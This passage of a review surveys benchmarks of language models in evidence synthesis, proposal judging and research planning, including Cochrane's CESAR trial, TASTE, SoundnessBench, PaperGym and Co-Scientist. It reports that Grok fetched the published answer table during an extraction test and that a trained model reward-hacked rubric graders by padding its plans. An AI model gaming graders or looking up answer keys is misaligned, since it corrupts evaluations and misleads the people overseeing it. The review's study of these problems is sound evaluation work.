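The human authors could hardly have lost this comparison, because their own published review was the answer key. Any mistake in it, such as a missed study or a miscopied number, would have counted as correct. Five of the paper's authors also graded the drafts by comparing them with that review. The test gives a fair picture of what an inexperienced user would have got from a chatbot in early 2025, but it can't support the general claim in the paper's title, partly because it covers only one review.

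It also produced a clear case of contamination. When the researchers gave Grok the papers and asked it to extract the data, it searched the web, found their published review, and presented the table from that review, so they had to leave out Grok's score.

### Missing safeguards

Few researchers who test models on reviews describe how they guarded against problems like this. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) examined 229 studies, published up to December 2025, that tested language models on 440 review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1 for completeness of reporting, the studies averaged 0.52 overall, 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the protocol.

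Researchers usually try several wordings of the instructions they give a model and keep the one that works best. If they choose it using the same papers on which they later report the score, the wording may suit those papers and do worse on others. They can avoid this by setting the test papers aside before adjusting anything. Lai and colleagues found that researchers reported doing so in only one of the 440 tasks, though some may have done it without saying so. The researchers claimed that the model outperformed some comparator in 65% of the tasks, and that it was ready for practical use, usually with qualifications, in 47.5%. Cao, who led the otto-SR study, is among Lai's co-authors.

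### Cochrane's own trial

Cochrane has designed a study that avoids several of these weaknesses. In *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) plan to compare three ways of screening abstracts, screening full papers and extracting data for updates of real Cochrane reviews. Two trained researchers will do each task independently, as is usual, or work with an AI tool, or the tool will work alone. Because the updates are still in progress, a model cannot have memorised the finished versions.

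The design comes from COVID-19 drug trials in which several treatments shared one control group and researchers could drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again. This suits AI tools, which change faster than researchers can organise a conventional trial. Cochrane chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions and put five more on a reserve list. otto-SR and Elicit reached the final nine but were not among the two chosen.

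Cochrane runs the study, so the developers aren't evaluating their own tools, but the lead investigator, Gartlehner, has an institutional link to one developer. In slides for the US National Academies, he discloses that the research institute RTI International, one of the institutions he is affiliated with, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He reports no personal interest in either tool.

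The slides also give the rules for dropping a tool. In screening, a tool is dropped if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%. A tool is also dropped if major errors, meaning those that could lead to a wrong conclusion, make up more than 3% of what it extracts.

The result of the second screening rule depends on how many eligible studies the updates contain. If a tool finds 45 out of 50, its sensitivity is 90% and the interval reaches about 96%, so CESAR keeps it. If it finds 450 out of 500, its sensitivity is the same but the interval reaches only about 92%, so CESAR drops it. With only 10 to 15 updates, CESAR may keep a mediocre tool because there are too few studies to show that it falls short. Many people couldn't meet this standard either. The researchers in the otto-SR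 test had a sensitivity of 81.7%, which would clear the 80% floor but fail the second rule in all but a very small sample.

These limits come largely from a survey, because Cochrane found no agreement among researchers on what counts as good enough. Many of the 92 respondents to the survey, which Flemyng led, supported using AI as long as its mistakes did not change a review's findings, a condition nobody had measured. CESAR therefore tracks how errors affect the meta-analysis and the certainty rating. It also runs each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether the answers change. It times each task until someone has verified the output, which should give a more realistic figure than otto-SR's two days.

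The trial's results will need cautious reading because the updates are a convenience sample, the analysis is descriptive, and all three tasks largely have an answer key. Cochrane (2026) said in September that it expected findings later in the year, and the University for Continuing Education Krems gave 30 November as the project's end date. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

In the meantime, Cochrane lets authors use AI if they can show that it does not compromise the rigour of the review. It refers them to RAISE, guidance on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis by more than 30 authors from several organisations. The March 2026 version sorts uses into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use", according to the task and the type of tool. For example, an author may use a search agent such as Elicit to get a first sense of the literature,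 but not for the formal search. If a chatbot drafts the protocol, a person has to check it. For some other uses, authors must first test the tool within their own review. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* (2026), which reports on a two-year research programme, supports this caution. It concludes that AI performed very well under expert supervision but was not ready to act as an independent agent.

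### From the evidence to the decision

A funder could have a review that includes every eligible study and reports every number correctly, and still not know whether to pay for a water programme. Under GRADE, the system Cochrane uses to rate the certainty of evidence, reviewers lower the rating when the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the review's question. But the funder's question is usually narrower than the review's, because it concerns particular villages with their own water sources, death rates and health services.

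How many people use the chlorine may matter more than anything in the review. Suppose that in the pooled trials 60% of households drank chlorinated water and child deaths fell by 23%. If only 20% of households drink it in the new programme, and the benefit is proportional to use, deaths would fall by about 8%. The 23% and perhaps the 60% can be taken from the review, but the 20% has to be estimated from other sources. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as Evidence Action's were in Malawi and Uganda.

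Language models can help look for such differences, but the evidence for relying on them here is weaker. The AI Search Evidence Wiki reports that combining human and model ratings may improve simple checklist assessments, but the apparent benefit is much smaller when the task requires complex judgement about context. Sometimes no existing study would settle the matter, and the funder has to decide which new study to pay for.

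## Choosing between research proposals: agreement with expert judges

Funders often choose new studies by asking specialists to read research proposals, which are short statements of a question and how to study it. The specialists can compare only the ideas because the work hasn't been done yet. Researchers have mostly tested whether a language model can do this job by measuring how often it prefers the same proposals as the specialists.

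*TASTE* tests judgement of proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so reviewers rarely have a result to check a proposal against. Baig and colleagues argue that researchers may need to automate some of this work if AI development speeds up, and that choosing a poor direction at the start can waste a lot of time.

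### How the proposals were written and scored

Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to fellows on an Anthropic research programme. Each described a project that one or two people could finish in four months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote a question that might have prompted it. One question, for example, was what research would help when defences score well on tests but fail against new attacks in real use. The team removed questions that were vague or gave away the original idea, added some of its own, and ended with 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote about 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, mostly by the same model, cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

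Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four judges for each question. They scored every proposal from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for something a full-time safety researcher might write. They also rated their confidence in each set of three as weak, medium or strong. The four judges then split into pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores. The two pairs never discussed the proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's judgements against the other's.

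### From 53% agreement to 77%

At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then looked for conditions under which the researchers agreed more often.

| Preferences counted | Number | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
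| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 19 | 83% |
| The same, but for proposals answering different questions | 147 | 79% |
| Final test | 85 | 77% |

Discussion raised agreement only where the researcher felt strongly confident. That rise, from 59% to 68%, could be due to chance because there were so few preferences. The largest gain in agreement, about 15 points, came from dropping pairs with close scores.

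That last filter left very few pairs, so the team also compared proposals written for different questions, using their existing scores. One proposal then appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The "right" answer for each pair is the preference of one confident researcher.

Often nobody in the other pair of researchers had scored both proposals. To estimate human agreement, Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score at random for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. The proposal with the higher score matched the answer key in 77% of the 85 proposal pairs without a tie. The team thinks this slightly understates agreement, because people use a five-point scale differently. Agreement was 83% when they counted only the 50 proposal pairs for which another researcher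 had scored both proposals.

Agreement between two experts understates how often each is right. If they are equally good and their mistakes are independent, 77% agreement means each is right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement means about 62%. Even a perfect judge would then score only about 87% on *TASTE*.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Discussion can resolve most of these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Two competent people could still disagree on these points after a much longer discussion.

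### What the models scored

Baig and colleagues showed 19 models both proposals in each pair and asked for the probability that the experts preferred each one. They averaged the answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%.

A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 percentage points, so about 95% of such models would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score is at the upper edge of that range. It was also the best of 19 models, and if all 19 guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% a little under half the time. The true uncertainty is larger than 5.2 points because the same proposal can appear in ten pairs.

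Other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, more than three standard errors above chance. But all these figures come from the same small set of pairs, so they aren't independent evidence.

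If the 69% comes from the same runs as the 60%, it implies that Fable 5 chose the experts' favourite in only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A likely reason is that models gave weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although their instructions, like the experts', told them not to dwell on it. For these pairs, 42% of the models' explanations were based mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Some of the shortfall may therefore reflect a failure to follow instructions about what to value rather than an inability to recognise a good project.

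Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, and the models whose probabilities changed most tended to score worst. Showing models examples of the experts' past choices helped some but not others. Baig and colleagues concluded from the models' explanations that the models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

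Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the leading models on general tests of how well agents carry out tasks.

### Was the comparison fair?

The experts spent an average of only ten minutes on each proposal. For each batch of five questions, which contained 15 proposals, they spent 90 minutes working alone and another 60 minutes in discussion. They could easily overlook a missing control group in that time, and they sometimes rated work outside their own speciality. The models judged only from the text they were given and could not search for earlier studies.

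The researchers also talked to a colleague before settling on their final scores, whereas each model answered alone, although Baig and colleagues let models reason for longer. The result therefore supports the claim that models do worse than confident researchers who have talked to a colleague, but it doesn't show that they do worse than one researcher reading alone. On the unfiltered pairs, a researcher's first impressions matched other people's only 53% of the time.

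The choice of pairs favours people too. Baig and colleagues measured human agreement only on pairs where a human judge had felt sure and seen a wide gap, and they did not select for pairs on which a model was confident. Opus 4.6 had also written the proposals and done most of the screening before the judges saw them. If it discarded the proposals that a model can recognise as weak, the remaining ones differ mainly in ways that are hard for models to detect. Real applications would still include some of those weak proposals, and a model might be useful for removing them.

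Baig and colleagues use human judgement as the standard because, they argue, it is the only ground truth available for the tasks that are hardest to verify. The right answer is unclear where people disagree, so the team looked for cases where they agree. It started from real proposals to keep the generated ones realistic, and added the discussion to remove errors such as misreading. The team also argues that a model able to predict experts' judgements would be useful in itself, because it could stand in for a colleague's feedback. They accept that ten researchers recruited through two organisations may not represent the field, and recommend that future tests give judges proposals closer to their own expertise.

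### Models that approve too much

*TASTE* requires a model to choose one of two proposals, whereas a funder may need to reject both. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a proposal whose experiments could not properly test its hypothesis. The experiments might use an unsuitable baseline or the wrong measure of success, or test data might leak into training.

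Ho and colleagues started from 35,209 papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. They used the soundness scores as proxy labels, keeping papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores, and dropping those with middling scores. A model then reconstructed a proposal from each paper, copying the hypothesis and planned experiments almost word for word and leaving out the results. The final set has 1,099 proposals, 641 labeled sound and 458 unsound.

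Under ordinary instructions, 12 models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. A funder who relied on a model with these approval rates would approve about 927 of the 1,099 proposals. Of those, 37% would be unsound, only slightly below the 42% in the full set.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to treat a proposal as unsound unless the idea and the design were clearly strong. The mean false-positive rate fell to 19.9%, but the models approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals. They rejected more proposals without getting better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Averaging the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved gives 59% under the ordinary instructions and 58% under the strict ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

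The strict instructions affected individual models very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 under ordinary instructions, rejecting 65% of unsound proposals and approving 75% of sound ones, but under the strict instructions it rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 approved almost everything under ordinary instructions, but under the strict ones it rejected 72% of unsound proposals and approved 66% of sound ones. Anyone using a model to screen proposals would therefore have to tune the instructions for that model, using proposals whose quality they already know.

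The proxy labels are weak evidence of a plan's soundness because reviewers had read the finished papers. They may have marked some down for mistakes in the analysis that nobody could have foreseen from the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labelled unsound, so the reviewers' extra information can't explain most of the bias.

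However, only one researcher judged each of the 327 proposals, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. If some labels are mistaken, a model that rightly approves a good proposal may be marked wrong. This could account for part of the 64.8%, but it could hardly explain the results of a model such as Meta's LLaMA 3.3, which approved 98% of the proposals that conference reviewers had rated unsound. Ho and colleagues also report that the bias persisted when an agent could consult the literature, and after they had checked for contamination from public papers.

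### Sorting ideas by where they were published

Leading models also rated ideas in the social sciences generously. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced recent journal articles to pitches, each containing the research question and its theoretical framing. Judges sorted the pitches into four tiers and were scored against the standing of the journal that had published each article. The researchers examined management research most closely, using 120 pitches with 30 in each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

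| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the eleven models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude ties, which removed 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors. The editors' agreement on exact tiers was close to chance (kappa 0.05), though they roughly agreed on which pitches were better. The best model was Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, which Gong and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further, on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with the tier of its journal.

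Six of the 11 leading models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. Three other leading models also placed individual pitches poorly, but when they had to pick the better of two, they chose the one from the higher journal tier in 74% to 79% of 300 pairs. This suggests asking a model to compare proposals and letting someone else decide how good a proposal must be. The models in *TASTE* did much worse at comparing pairs, which is a reason for caution, though they were judging proposals that a model had written and were scored against a different kind of label.

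### Predicting publication and judging quality

Gong and colleagues argue that journals' records are a better guide than any single reviewer. Individual reviewers barely agree, but a field's journals combine many thousands of their decisions over decades. This is a reasonable defence against random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not against errors that reviewers share. If most editors in a field favour fashionable topics, the record will have the same bias, and so will a model trained on it.

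Editors also judge more than the idea. Gong and colleagues removed each article's methods and results from the pitch, but the editors had seen both when they accepted the article. A modest question may have reached a top journal because its answer was striking, and an excellent question may have ended up in a minor one because the data were poor. Even a perfect judge of ideas would therefore place some of these pitches in the wrong tier. The pitches also exclude ideas that no journal accepted, which are the ones a funder would most like to avoid.

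The comparison with the editors is also uneven, because the fine-tuned model was trained on thousands of examples of the exact label it had to predict, while each editor rated eight pitches. The model's lead of nearly 18 points shows that it had learned how management journals sort papers, but is weak evidence that it would choose better research than the editors.

The model might rely on clues that have little to do with merit, such as the topic, since journals specialise. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would then have done well too, but these models scored close to chance. However, an untrained model may not know which topics go with which tier, and training could teach it that. When the team cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the score of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, which suggests that the model had learned something about the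 ideas themselves. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so much of its success had depended on details of the longer text.

The standard also changes over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, ahead of the editors' vote, but it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues attribute this to growing competition for space in journals. More submissions don't make an idea less worth testing, so this part of what the model predicts reflects conditions at journals rather than quality.

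Gong and colleagues themselves call the tier a proxy, and recommend using such models for triage. When the fine-tuned models were restricted to the 10% of pitches they were most confident about, they placed an average of 94.6% correctly across the eight social sciences studied. People would judge the rest. This could save an editor with too many submissions a lot of time, provided the aim is to reproduce the journal's past decisions.

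### What expert preference can stand for

Using experts' preferences as the ground truth has several advantages. They are available before anyone has spent money on a study, and funding panels already rely on them. Researchers can also measure how much the experts disagree and ask them why, as Baig and colleagues did.

Other proxies also have problems. *TastyBench* (2025) uses how quickly papers gather citations. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on journal prestige and the authors' connections. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then measured how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. The models resembled human researchers in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. Like other scores based on resemblance to later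 papers, this one would penalize a good but original proposal.

The main argument against using expert preference as the standard is that it penalises a model for being right when the experts are wrong. This matters little while models score 60%. It would matter much more if a developer trained a model to agree with experts, because the model would learn their blind spots along with their knowledge, and learning either would raise its test score. A rubric could make the experts' reasons explicit, but it would still contain their assumptions.

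A preference between whole proposals also reflects two skills, choosing a question and designing a study to answer it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separated them by comparing models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. If the same holds in AI safety, a single score for each proposal would hide the difference between the two skills.

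Judging models by their results can give quite a different picture of their abilities. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models used experiments to make progress on a problem in AI development, and the best model beat the best human experts recruited for comparison. But Sherburn chose the problems in advance, so the models never had to decide which were worth studying.

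## Writing research plans: rubrics, tournaments and tests that could fail

After a funder chooses a question, a researcher has to write a full research plan describing the methods, experiments and resources needed to answer it. Experts judge these plans as slowly as they judge short proposals, and disagree about them as often, so several groups grade plans with rubrics they derive from published papers on the same problem.

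### Turning a paper into a test

*Idea2Plan* (2025), by Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, uses 200 highlighted papers from ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference. It excludes papers that were public before October 2024, the training cutoff of the newest model tested, to avoid testing models on papers they had seen in training. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted each paper's research idea and the plan its authors had followed. A model then turned the plan into a rubric of yes/no questions in five sections: introduction, earlier literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. The model under test sees only the idea and writes its own plan, and a judge model answers the rubric's questions about that plan. The score is the share of yes answers in each section, averaged over the sections and then over the papers.

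One of the papers studied the quality of the answers models give under jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, applied jailbreaks, and measured how often the answers were still right. GPT-5's plan met the criterion of defining a suitable measure of accuracy. It failed two others because it didn't include an analysis of whether accuracy fell more on harder tasks and didn't cite a particular jailbreak paper or similar work.

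With a one-line instruction, GPT-5 scored 62%, o4-mini 46% and Microsoft's small Phi-4 19%. GPT-5's weakest section was earlier literature, at 48%. Letting it search for papers did not raise its overall score. The search tool had to block the original paper and everything that cited it, because in early trials a search for the idea could find the paper.

Eight AI researchers and doctoral students each rated the rubric for a paper in their own field. Average ratings ranged from 4.0 out of 5 ("acceptable with some issues") for the introduction and methods questions to 4.75 for the ethics questions. But the experts rated whether the questions covered the essential parts of a plan, so a rubric could score well and still demand things that a good plan could leave out.

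The check on the judges was more thorough. Two people graded 30 plans question by question and agreed on 88.4% of the answers, and a third person settled the disagreements. The judge model o4-mini found 92% of the criteria that these graders counted as met, but the graders rejected about 14% of those it marked as met. All five judge models tended to be too lenient, like the models that approved too many unsound proposals. Huang and colleagues used o4-mini, which cost 10 cents a plan, although GPT-5 was more accurate at 17 cents. These results are good, but checking whether a plan contains an analysis is easier than deciding whether the plan would work.

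### Training a model on the rubric

A rubric that a model can grade cheaply can also supply a training signal. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, extracted goals and rubrics from 6,872 machine-learning papers and trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on them. One round of training works as follows:

1. The model reads a research goal and writes eight plans.
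2. A frozen copy of the same model grades each plan against ten criteria from the paper. The copy also sees a summary of the paper's own solution, while the model that writes the plans sees neither.
3. For each criterion, the copy lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan breaks. These require, for example, specific detail, no overlooked flaws and no needless expense. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty.
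4. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan runs over 750 words.
5. Training makes the plans that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

A plan that meets six of the ten criteria earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it is 800 words long. A model can learn from having a copy of itself grade its plans, because checking a plan against a list of criteria is easier than writing a good plan without one.

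Goel and colleagues tested whether the plans had improved by having 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts were told that both plans were AI-generated. After catching one annotator using a language model in a pilot, the team hid instructions in white text to expose anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated it 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the untrained model's plan.

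All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals, and all three rejected it on 2. These counts add little to the 70% preference rate. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, all three would prefer it on about 34 goals and reject it on about 3.

The trained model's plans won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. The experts noted that its plans included more rigorous evaluations, but the model had also learned to make the plans more complicated. Goel and colleagues attribute the added complexity to the grader, which was poor at recognising unnecessary effort.

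Outside machine learning, the evidence comes only from judge models. Three judges gave the trained models' plans scores that were 12% to 22% higher in relative terms, on goals from machine learning, medical papers and recent preprints. Training on medical goals also raised scores on machine-learning goals by 15%, which suggests that the model had learned general habits of thorough planning.

### Does a different plan lose marks?

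A published paper records one way of solving a problem, which may not be the best. For example, one of Goel and colleagues' goals is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of the grading criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Another requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools. A plan that used records of real tool use instead could achieve the goal just as well, but it would fail that criterion.

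Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, worry more about criteria that repeat the question, because a model can meet them by paraphrasing it. They had a model judge which criteria anyone could infer from the question alone. These made up 31% of the criteria in Goel's machine-learning set and 3.7% in their own. To keep the share low, they write each question from a paper's aims and background, and select criteria by their importance to the paper's methods and experiments.

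This makes paraphrasing less effective, but it may make the other problem worse, because a criterion that nobody could infer from the question may be one that only the paper's own approach satisfies. PaperGym also instructs its grader to withhold a mark unless the plan handles that point at least as well as the paper's solution. Criteria that repeat the question still have some value, since they penalize plans that ignore the instructions.

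All three teams tried to leave room for alternatives to the paper's approach. Huang and colleagues asked for questions about high-level choices that any reasonable plan should address. The PaperGym team added criteria drawn from the question alone. Goel and colleagues told the model that wrote the criteria to include only essential features. Their experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary, but a good plan could fail the other 16%. The experts also compared whole plans, so they could reward a good approach that the paper had not used. A more direct test would be to have specialists write strong plans that depart from the paper and count the marks those plans lose.

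Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 graded model-written summaries of the solutions in the papers that Goel's rubrics came from, and found that they met only 24% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues attribute the low score to important details missing from the summaries. A model with only 4 billion parameters scored 30% after training. Much of the score therefore depends on how fully a plan is written out.

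*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the ten later papers most similar to a proposal and scores the proposal by its closest match. Using ten papers instead of one gives credit for more than one direction, though the score is still biased against original ideas, as other such scores are. Experts compared 60 proposals from the trained model with proposals derived from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal in 25 pairs and the paper-derived proposal in 25, and judged the other 10 pairs equal.

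### Satisfying the judge without improving the plan

Training against a grader eventually exposes its weaknesses. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, the frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but from about step 120 the scores from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded, so the team used the version from step 100. This remedy requires a better judge than the one used in training, and the developer of the most capable model would have to rely on people for that.

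PaperGym trains a model to write research plans in two stages. In the first, a copy of the model is given the rubric and assigns probabilities to each next word as the model writes a plan. The model learns to match those probabilities without being given the rubric. In the second stage, the reward is weighted 70% toward paper-specific criteria and 30% toward general ones, so a plan that meets six of ten specific criteria and five of seven general ones scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.63. Together, the stages raised the average score of the largest model, Qwen3-8B, from 33.7 to 38.6 on five benchmarks, compared with 54.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

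Wang and colleagues also had three judge models compare the smallest model's whole plans with those of its untrained version. The trained model won 73.6% of comparisons overall after the first training stage but 68.2% after the second, although its benchmark average had gone up. Its win rate rose from 63% to 80% on novel insight and fell from 72% to 62% on scientific soundness. The team attributes this partly to reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing the task better. The model wrote longer answers to match more criteria and lost marks elsewhere because of the added complexity. Goel's 750-word limit is a partial defence because it removes the easiest way to gain marks, which is to write more. PaperGym's comparisons all rely on judge models, so they can reveal a conflict between two kinds of automatic score but can't show which one an expert would trust.

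Goel and colleagues compared judge models with their experts and found weak agreement. When choosing the better of two plans overall, GPT-5 matched the majority of experts 75% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.44), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 74% (0.27) and Claude Sonnet 4 50% (0.08). If the experts' votes were independent, a judge that always picked the trained model's plan would have matched the majority about 78% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, the least reliable of the three, was the judge used to guide development, though there it graded individual criteria rather than whole plans.

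These judges were stricter than people on single criteria, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. When the experts marked a criterion as met, the judges agreed only 22% to 49% of the time. The experts had accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it even imperfectly, whereas the judges rejected it if the plan broke any guideline. How lenient a model judge appears depends heavily on how its instructions define a pass. If one plan scores 40% on one rubric and another plan scores 60% on a different rubric, the scores are almost no help in deciding which plan is better.

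### Stating what would prove a proposal wrong

In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang and colleagues object to scoring ideas against later papers. They built Lit2Test, a benchmark with no answer key. Each of its 200 tasks gives a model four related machine-learning papers that leave some question unsettled. The model must name a gap in the literature, a hypothesis, and the smallest test that could decide it. It must also name the decisive measurement, one result that would support the hypothesis, and one that would refute it.

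In one task, the papers concern answering questions about long documents. One paper reports that retrieving passages and then reasoning about them reduces made-up facts, while another suggests that retrieving more text is enough. The winning proposal gave both methods the same amount of retrieved text, counted unsupported claims as that amount grew, and specified which result would refute its hypothesis. The losing proposal specified no such result and exceeded the budget.

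Four models each wrote one proposal per task, which gives six pairs per task and 1,200 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair twice, in both orders, without knowing which models had written the proposals. The ranking excludes 250 pairs in which its verdict depended on the order or included a tie. In the other 950, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A second judge from another company produced the same ranking. GPT-5.2 won only 90 of its 200 pairs against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lost 38, and the other 72 were undecided.

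The team also tested whether the judge was responding to content. They damaged one part of a proposal, such as its decisive measurement, and had the judge compare the damaged version with the original. The original won every time when the defect was obvious and usually won when it was subtler. Harmless rewording made no difference. This is better evidence than an agreement score alone, because the experimenters knew which version was worse.

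Three senior computer science undergraduates judged 90 pairs of proposals without knowing which models had written them. Their agreement on the winner was modest, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's verdict was stable on 60 of these pairs, and the students had a clear majority on 39 of those 60. The judge matched that majority on 34 of the 39 (87%), but this figure leaves out the pairs that either the judge or the students found hard.

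Requiring proposals to state a result that would refute them did little to separate the models. In a detailed review of 180 judgements, the judge found a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and falsifiability alone decided one. Most of the difference between the models came from how small and practical the test was and how well the measurement fitted the hypothesis. The team concludes that falsifiability is a minimum standard that current models usually meet when told to, and that requiring it makes proposals easier to check but not better.

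A proposal can also meet the standard with a very weak test. A plan for the Nigerian water pilot could say that a tenfold rise in *E. coli* would refute the case for chlorination. That prediction is falsifiable, but hardly any result would count against the programme. GiveWell's forecast that contamination would at least halve is much easier to get wrong, and so more informative if it comes true. Lit2Test's judge can penalise an easy test if it detects one, but nobody runs the tests, so the benchmark cannot show whether they would settle the research question.

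### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist uses model judges to choose hypotheses for real laboratories. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. One agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, another reviews them, and a third ranks them in a tournament. The ranking uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. Each hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it loses one.

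The ranking agent simulates a debate between scientists to pick a winner between highly ranked hypotheses, but gives lower-ranked ones a single quick comparison. Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the top hypotheses. The new versions compete alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. A separate agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

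Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more computing time. But the system's own judge assigned these ratings, so the rise doesn't establish that the hypotheses got better. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings have no independent ground truth.

Some of their other checks do use known answers. The reviewing agent rated already published ideas 6.1 out of 10 for novelty without web search and 2.4 with it. On a set of hard science questions, even with search, it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test used a small model from early 2025, and newer ones should do better.

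In a blinded comparison, biomedical experts set 11 research goals and ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on each. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best. However, four systems would average 2.5 if ranked at random, and with 11 goals chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact, at 3.6 and 3.1 out of 5. Gottweis and colleagues say the comparison is too small for reliable conclusions.

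### What the laboratory tests showed

Most of the laboratory work concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

| Task | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | 5 | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against leukaemia | 3 | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Combinations of leukaemia drugs | 7 | 5 had a more than additive effect in one cell line, 3 in another, 2 in both |
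| Targets for treating liver scarring | 3 | Drugs against 2 of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

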